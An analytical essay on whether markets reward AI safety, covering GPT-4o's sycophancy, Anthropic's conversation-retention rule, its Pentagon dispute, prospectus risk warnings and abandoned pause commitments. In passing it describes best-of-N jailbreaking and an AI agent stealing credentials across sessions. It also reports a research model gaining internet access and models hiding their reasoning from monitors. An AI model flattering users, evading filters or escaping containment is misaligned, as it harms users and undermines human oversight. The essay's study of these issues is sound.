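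OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it admitted that releasing the update despite its testers' doubts had been "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good report on an outage. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if users liked the new version.

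Public complaints got a bad update that flattered users withdrawn within days. But the complaints came mostly from people who had noticed the flattery, since anyone who believed it had no reason to object.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

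Many of the protesters valued GPT-4o for its warmth or its creative writing, and comfort from a chatbot isn't necessarily bad for a lonely person. People who had come to rely on the model could fairly resent losing it without warning.

Other users' families were suing OpenAI over the same model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died about two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so his parents' case concerns earlier versions of the model. If they are right, restoring the previous version did not solve the problem.

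Flattery from a chatbot can also harm people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a flattering model made participants more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends, yet they still trusted and preferred that model. The other person in the quarrel had no say in which chatbot the participant used.

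A company has more reason than an individual to dislike flattery. If an assistant tells a manager that a faulty budget looks excellent, the company loses money, and someone in another department may trace the loss to the assistant's praise. A lab that sells mainly to companies should therefore feel less pressure to build an assistant that flatters users. PitchBook (2026) put enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and noted that they stay because of contracts, whereas consumers stay only out of habit.

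Labs that sell to companies still face pressure to please users. Employees often choose which assistant to open, and a purchasing department that judges a product by how much employees use it could reward flattery. Labs also sell much the same models to consumers and companies, so habits a model learns from consumers' clicks can also show up in the products companies buy.

### Why Anthropic wanted to keep conversations

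Companies wanted Anthropic to relax a different kind of caution when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts to these models and all their responses for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that this overrode earlier zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing. Fable customers also had to accept that questions about hacking, biology or chemistry could be diverted to an older model, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions.

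Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each has an independent 1% chance, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. A single attempt may look like an oddly worded question, so the attack is much easier to recognise from all 300 together, which software that examines each request separately can't compare.

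Attacks can also continue for days. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that targeted roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Much of the benefit of stopping such an attack goes to organisations that may never have bought anything from Anthropic. Customers benefit too, because attackers sometimes steal a company's login and misuse Claude through its account.

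Only a small group of approved Anthropic employees could read a stored conversation, and only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Anthropic logged every access. It deleted the data after 30 days unless the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

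### Why companies wanted nothing kept

A law firm that uses Claude to prepare a case has to protect what its client told it in confidence, and banks and hospitals have similar duties. If Anthropic holds a copy of that information, a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it. In 2025 the court in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. Many companies would also have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts before letting Anthropic hold sensitive information.

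Executives also worried about trade secrets. Forlini (2026) reported fears in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that labs would learn customers' methods and then compete with them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that companies were giving up their own knowledge as well as money in exchange for AI, though Microsoft sells AI services of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both deny training their models on business customers' data without permission, but customers can't easily check this, so refusing to hand over the data is a sensible precaution.

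An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Its concern about privacy left other customers without an independent comparison.

Individual users had much less influence. Anthropic already kept their chats, so the new rule changed nothing for them. 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！* (2026) pointed out that companies were furious about 30-day retention, while Anthropic could keep an individual's chats, with the name removed, for up to five years if that person had let it use them for training. In 2025, Anthropic had asked existing users for that permission with a switch that was on by default.

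### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

On 19 August, OpenAI used the dispute to court Anthropic's customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that OpenAI would keep offering zero retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, so it also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns in conversations that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with a key only the customer holds. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but can't read the conversation.

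In a risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that its rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the report also warned that the rule could hurt Anthropic's business if rivals didn't do the same. When only one lab adopts a safeguard that customers dislike, the others can win those customers by leaving it out. Attackers can switch labs too, which makes the safeguard less effective.

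The day after OpenAI's offer, news leaked that Anthropic would let companies hold the data themselves. Anthropic had been discussing the idea with customers for some time, so OpenAI may only have hurried the announcement. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic said it had worked with more than 100 customers and had held discussions with every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

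Under the new scheme, a company can keep its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the company, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the company pays for the storage. The first customers got the system on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026).

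For some problems, this scheme could work better than the June rule. If a thief is using a bank's login at three in the morning, the bank's security staff are more likely than Anthropic's to know that nobody should be working then. But the scheme is weaker if the customer is the attacker, or if nobody there reads the warnings. OpenAI at least receives a label that helps it decide whether to act against a customer.

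Customer demand also led Anthropic to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new scheme was ready. For about 12 weeks, those companies could use the models without the stored records that Anthropic had considered necessary in June.

The two labs' schemes have become more alike. 新智元 wrote in August that OpenAI wouldn't require customers to keep the data, but OpenAI now tells customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage they control. It also reserves the right to make some models ineligible for zero retention. In both schemes, the lab's software has to read the conversations even though its employees can't. Neither lab had published an independent audit of its design when the plans were announced in August, so buyers had to take the privacy claims largely on trust.

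### What the retention rule cost

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The effect on total sales is harder to measure. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in companies' AI spending and that Fable had attracted less business than expected. The figures, from the payments company Ramp, covered more than 70,000 American firms but didn't show why they bought what they did.

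*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, including data retention, customers' dislike of some of its other models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Fable was at the centre of a separate dispute with the US government in June. Fortune (2026) cited reports that Amazon's researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable just by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House.

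Even at its slower rate, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. If the retention rule reduced revenue by only 1%, it cost the company about $170 million that quarter. Anthropic could afford that, but a loss of that size is a strong reason to look for a compromise.

Losing customers can also defeat the purpose of the safeguard. Forlini found companies considering open models. These are often less capable, but companies can download and run them on their own computers, where the developers can't monitor their use. A company that left Claude for an open model would have escaped Anthropic's monitoring, so storing the records on the customer's side may catch more misuse than a stricter rule that drives customers away.

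### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. It later asked Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use Claude and to allow any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department, which his administration calls the Department of War, then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

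The government argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a software supplier, should decide how to use what the military buys, as long as they obey the law. Officials said that they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, which they considered illegal, and that the military already had rules for autonomous weapons. They also told a court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. This is a serious concern for any armed force, since a commander under attack can't stop to ask a supplier whether the contract covers the next order.

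Anthropic objected to a buyer using its AI in autonomous weapons partly because of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's best AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. A more reliable model could eventually remove much of that objection.

Better reliability would make the surveillance problem worse. Amodei argued that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would please the buyer more, but everyone else would lose more privacy. People under surveillance can't cancel the contract, so their protection has to come from the law or from a seller willing to lose the sale.

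Within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military with models for classified work. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, after critics doubted that the wording was strong enough, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI from the military, although it may have made other labs' terms a little stricter.

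### Sign-ups, contracts and the courts

Many individuals sided with Anthropic. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, US downloads of the Claude app rose by 37% on the Friday of the government's announcement and by a further 51% on Saturday. That Saturday, people uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often as the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. These customers were rewarding a company for protecting other people as well as them, though deleting a free app takes very little effort.

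The military contract was worth at most $100 million a year. About 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year would bring in the same amount. But most people who download an app never pay for it, and a rush of downloads over one weekend doesn't show how many stayed.

The "supply-chain risk" label threatened much larger sales. In court papers in March, Anthropic said that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it with concerns, and that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the damage, since it was asking a judge to intervene. But in Ramp's data, the share of American firms paying for Anthropic's products rose from about a quarter in February to about a third in April. Programmers' enthusiasm for Claude probably contributed more to that rise than the dispute did, but the label clearly didn't make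 companies leave in large numbers.

The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. Anthropic had sued in two courts because the department relied on two laws, one of which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In August 2026 a district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided panel of the appeals court upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

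In its prospectus that month, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even a military supplier that agrees with Anthropic about surveillance has a practical reason to hesitate, because if it builds Claude into its products and the designation stands, it may have to remove it. It can avoid that risk by choosing a rival's model.

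## Customer trust and catastrophic risk at AI labs

Catastrophic risks from AI are risks of very large harm to society. For example, a terrorist might use a model to help make a dangerous virus, or a model might escape its developer's control and disable hospitals' computers. Such an event would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from an AI lab. Customers would suffer too, but each has little reason to pay more for a model that makes it slightly less likely.

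### The case that buyers reward safe AI

In a December 2025 interview covered in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Anthropic's president argued that customers will reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said. She compared Anthropic's openness about its models' faults to a carmaker releasing crash-test videos, which may shock buyers but can win sales if the carmaker then improves the car. She also argued that companies that build their daily work around AI will avoid models that hallucinate more or produce more harmful content.

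The car comparison also shows the argument's weakness, which is that customers mostly demand safety features that protect themselves. Families pay for better airbags, but few car buyers ask about softer bonnets, which protect pedestrians.

Customers may help pay for safety work that mainly protects other people. A bank choosing an AI supplier can't inspect the model, so it may treat a lab's research on biological weapons as a sign that the lab is careful about everything. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. But these customers are paying for a reputation, and a lab can sometimes get one more cheaply by publishing a long report than by delaying a model.

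Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, often describes a "race to the top", in which a lab that adopts a good practice pressures its rivals to copy it. His favourite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it when it had no commercial use, and other labs later built their own teams. The labs' safety policies followed a similar pattern. Anthropic published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and comparable frameworks followed from OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

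Customers probably had little to do with those policies. Governments had begun holding summits on AI safety, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such policies. Labs also compete for researchers, many of whom care about these risks and can change jobs more easily than a bank can change its software.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious argument in *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. He expected society to become so worried about powerful AI that a lab might be unable to use its best system until it showed that the system was under control. Alignment would then be what kept labs from making money, and the lab that solved it would beat its rivals, including those in China.

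Aschenbrenner's argument relies on governments and the public as much as on customers, so it could hold even if buyers cared only about themselves. So far, though, worry about alignment has rarely stopped a lab from selling a model. More than a billion people now use AI, although methods for aligning it are still imperfect. Labs have been able to sell systems that are safe enough for a customer's purposes, a much lower standard than he had in mind.

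### Problems that block sales

Sceptics reply that the market pays for only as much alignment as a product needs to sell. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Companies have strong commercial reasons to make an AI system do what its user wants, but he was more worried about what happens when many systems act for many people with conflicting aims, a problem that no single customer would pay to solve.

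The history of training models on people's ratings supports part of this. In 2017, researchers including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano showed how to train an AI system on human judgements of its behaviour. They wanted to make AI safer, but the method also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Some critics complained that the research had hastened the AI boom. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing in part that companies would soon have adopted something similar anyway. If he is right, the research did less harm than the critics think and deserves less credit for making those products safer.

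The same reasoning applies to charities that fund safety research. Suppose a foundation gives a university $10 million to work on prompt injection, which customers already complain about. If labs respond by cancelling $8 million of their own work on the problem, the grant adds only $2 million of research. The labs can spend the $8 million they saved on anything, including more capable models. The foundation might achieve more by paying for research that no customer would miss, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims from its developer.

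There are good replies to this argument. Universities publish results that a lab may keep secret, and outsiders can criticise a product that the lab's own staff might defend. Work is also more valuable if it is done before customers demand it. The argument is a reason to ask what the labs would have done otherwise, which is often hard to know, but not to abandon every problem with a commercial use.

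A lab can also have too little financial reason to prevent a very large catastrophe, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a lab's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so society would benefit from a precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion a year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it began the paperwork to go public. At that value, the risk would have an expected cost to its owners of at most $965 million a year, less than a third of the cost of the precaution.

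Making the lab legally liable wouldn't fully solve this, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. Insurance wouldn't fully solve it either. As Nolan reported, Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes customers' concern about safety as a commercial matter. Anthropic warned that a lapse could cost it revenue because enterprise buyers have heightened expectations of the company. It also warned that its precautions could slow its gains against rivals. These warnings are useful evidence because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus, the document it files before selling shares to the public.

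Both warnings are believable. A customer who chose Anthropic because it seemed careful has more reason to feel cheated by a careless mistake, but may still leave if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is testing. In February Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic faced "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work, according to Fortune (2026).

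Anthropic's spending plans increase that pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company has committed to huge payments for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter sales, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. Both a scandal that drove customers away and a cautious delay would be very expensive. Holding back a model for three months would cost about $1.7 billion if it reduced revenue by 10%.

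Anthropic can afford some caution. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand and that in the first half of the year it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. He also thought Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. That would make sense, since its readers were potential investors.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page document for investors. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, had 38 in a document of more than 250 pages. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also warned about serious incidents involving other companies' AI. An accident at one lab could frighten customers away from all of them, so each lab has an interest in its rivals'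 safety but can also benefit from precautions it hasn't paid for.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, objected that the prospectus covers these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. He gave the example of a doctor whose skills had declined after she came to rely on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. This is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it means that the most detailed public account of Anthropic's risks leaves out harms that wouldn't affect the company's finances.

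Some dangers would hurt Anthropic as well as the public. Its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. Nolan quoted its warning that misbehaving models could undermine that work and plant weaknesses in future models. Anthropic has a strong business reason to prevent this, whatever its customers think. But according to Mowshowitz, it also expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, so business reasons also push it towards the situation it warns about.

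It is harder to establish how much Anthropic spends on preventing catastrophe. US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. Any such figure would also depend on how broadly the company defined safety. For example, work that stops a coding agent from faking its test results is both safety research and product improvement. An investor could learn more from a narrower number, such as the computing power used for safety research that isn't expected to improve any product.

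In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, over four years. In May 2024, just after OpenAI broke up the team doing this work, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise technically ran until 2027, and OpenAI published no running total, so customers could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

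Anthropic relies on its unusual structure to protect safety work from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust generally chooses most of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

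Anthropic's structure makes it difficult for new shareholders to force the company to cut safety work. They had a lot of money at stake by November, when Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the structure doesn't require any particular safety work. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, reported experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The structure mainly protects the founders' judgement, so it reassures only people who trust them.

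### Published research, safety tests and outside grades

Strauss and colleagues compared safety and reliability research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, using 1,178 papers selected from 9,439 on generative AI. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. If customers' complaints determined what labs study, most of their published safety research would instead concern faults in products.

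The study's labels are broad, so its result is less reassuring about catastrophic risk than it looks. "Alignment" includes teaching a model to follow instructions, which every customer wants, and a lab has to test a model to know what it is selling. A paper on a distant danger also reveals less to rivals than one on fixing a product, and it improves a lab's reputation. The study can't separate these explanations because it counts papers rather than money, and its data end before the labs' most recent work.

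In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues questioned whether better scores on safety tests meant that models were getting safer. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score.

Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models did better on questions about ethics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and announce a safety improvement without changing its approach to safety. Scores didn't improve in the same way on tests of sycophancy or of a model's willingness to deceive or seek power in games. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

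Customers who buy a more capable model also get a more truthful one, and nobody has to persuade them to pay for the truthfulness. Problems that don't improve with capability need separate funding. A truthfulness test can still be useful when its scores correlate closely with capability, because a truthful model is safer in some ways and a particular training method might improve truthfulness without improving capability. The models tested are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning about how to read safety scores than as a guide to current products.

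Outside experts can grade AI companies on their conduct as well as their scores. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, published an independent expert panel's grades for eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the Chinese company Alibaba got D-. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

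The grades suggest that the leading labs have gone much further with precautions their customers can use than with preparations for a catastrophe, though the institute has strong views, and a company that publishes little may look worse than it is. A buyer could use the grades to choose a supplier, but they give little reason to prefer one of two close competitors when both received a C+.

### What prompted the costly precautions

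A lab shows more commitment by giving something up than by publishing a paper. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

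No customer seems to have asked for the September pause. Customers weren't using the research model, and they could presumably keep using the ones already on sale. OpenAI had its own good reasons to act, since a model that escapes its restricted environment could damage the company's systems or leak its secrets. The episode gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument, because a failure of control stopped a lab from working on its best models, though only for 11 days.

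Labs have also begun to let outsiders watch them work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They too can publish independently, but OpenAI agrees a scope with each and can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

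This is a better arrangement than the Common Criteria, under which vendors paid their evaluators. METR has said it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations. But the labs invited their evaluators and can turn them away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. It matters a lot whether the agreements continue after the first seriously damaging report.

The speed of OpenAI's announcement fits the idea of a race to the top. Customers may have played a part, because a favourable report from METR could reassure a bank's risk committee. Dario Amodei's convictions better explain Anthropic's decision. In September he had written an essay about pacing frontier AI development and had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the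 rest of the pacing proposal only if the whole industry does.

Suppose two labs each earn $60 billion a year, and a three-month pause by one would let the other take 5% of its sales. A lab that pauses alone loses $3 billion a year to its rival. If both pause, neither gains on the other and the public gets the full benefit of the delay. Customers can't arrange a joint pause, because each of them does better by buying from whichever lab keeps going. The labs may not be able to arrange one either, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. A government would probably have to require or permit the pause.

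Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and promised regular reports on its models' risks instead. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors moved ahead.

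Tech Trenches compared the change with Anthropic's valuation. The commitment existed when the company was worth $4 billion, was still there at $183 billion in September 2025, and disappeared at $380 billion. The author didn't claim that one caused the other, and the dates alone aren't enough to establish that. AI was also becoming more capable over those years, so keeping the promise was becoming more likely to require a sacrifice.

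Kaplan's argument has some merit, since the world may be no safer if a careful lab stops and a careless one takes its customers. But every lab could make the same argument, and it would excuse all of them from stopping. A promise to pause was most valuable when competitors were gaining, because a lab that had nothing to lose by pausing wouldn't need a promise to make it do so.

Anthropic continued to argue for collective restraint, and in June its research institute recommended that the world keep the option to slow or pause frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* noted that the recommendation came in the same week that the company first filed to sell shares, but rejected the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had recently accepted a real loss for one of its safety positions. Its refusal to drop the limits on military use, with a government contract at stake, is better evidence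 of its sincerity than anything in its policies. The refusal also protected people who weren't its customers, so its founders' convictions explain it much better than the market does.

Customers seldom look for some of the growing dangers in AI, and they have no reason to complain about them when they get the right answer faster. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning. Anthropic similarly warned its investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

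### Buyers who choose cheaper models

Customers would put more pressure on labs to prevent catastrophes if they refused to buy from the less careful ones. Many American companies are instead choosing open, downloadable models from China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The Record, which covered their report, reported that the models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

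A year earlier, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba its D- two months later. Chesky probably had not consulted the previous edition of the grades before choosing software to answer routine customer questions.

The savings can be very large. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If precautions against catastrophe added 5% to the price, that customer would have paid $25 million for them. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs and growing.

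Open models also let buyers keep their data private, but they give the public less protection. An attacker can escape the developer's monitoring and train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The House chairs' security concern was mainly American dependence on Chinese technology, and they recommended building more open models in the United States. That would give Airbnb a domestic supplier, but anyone who downloaded the models could still misuse them in the same ways.
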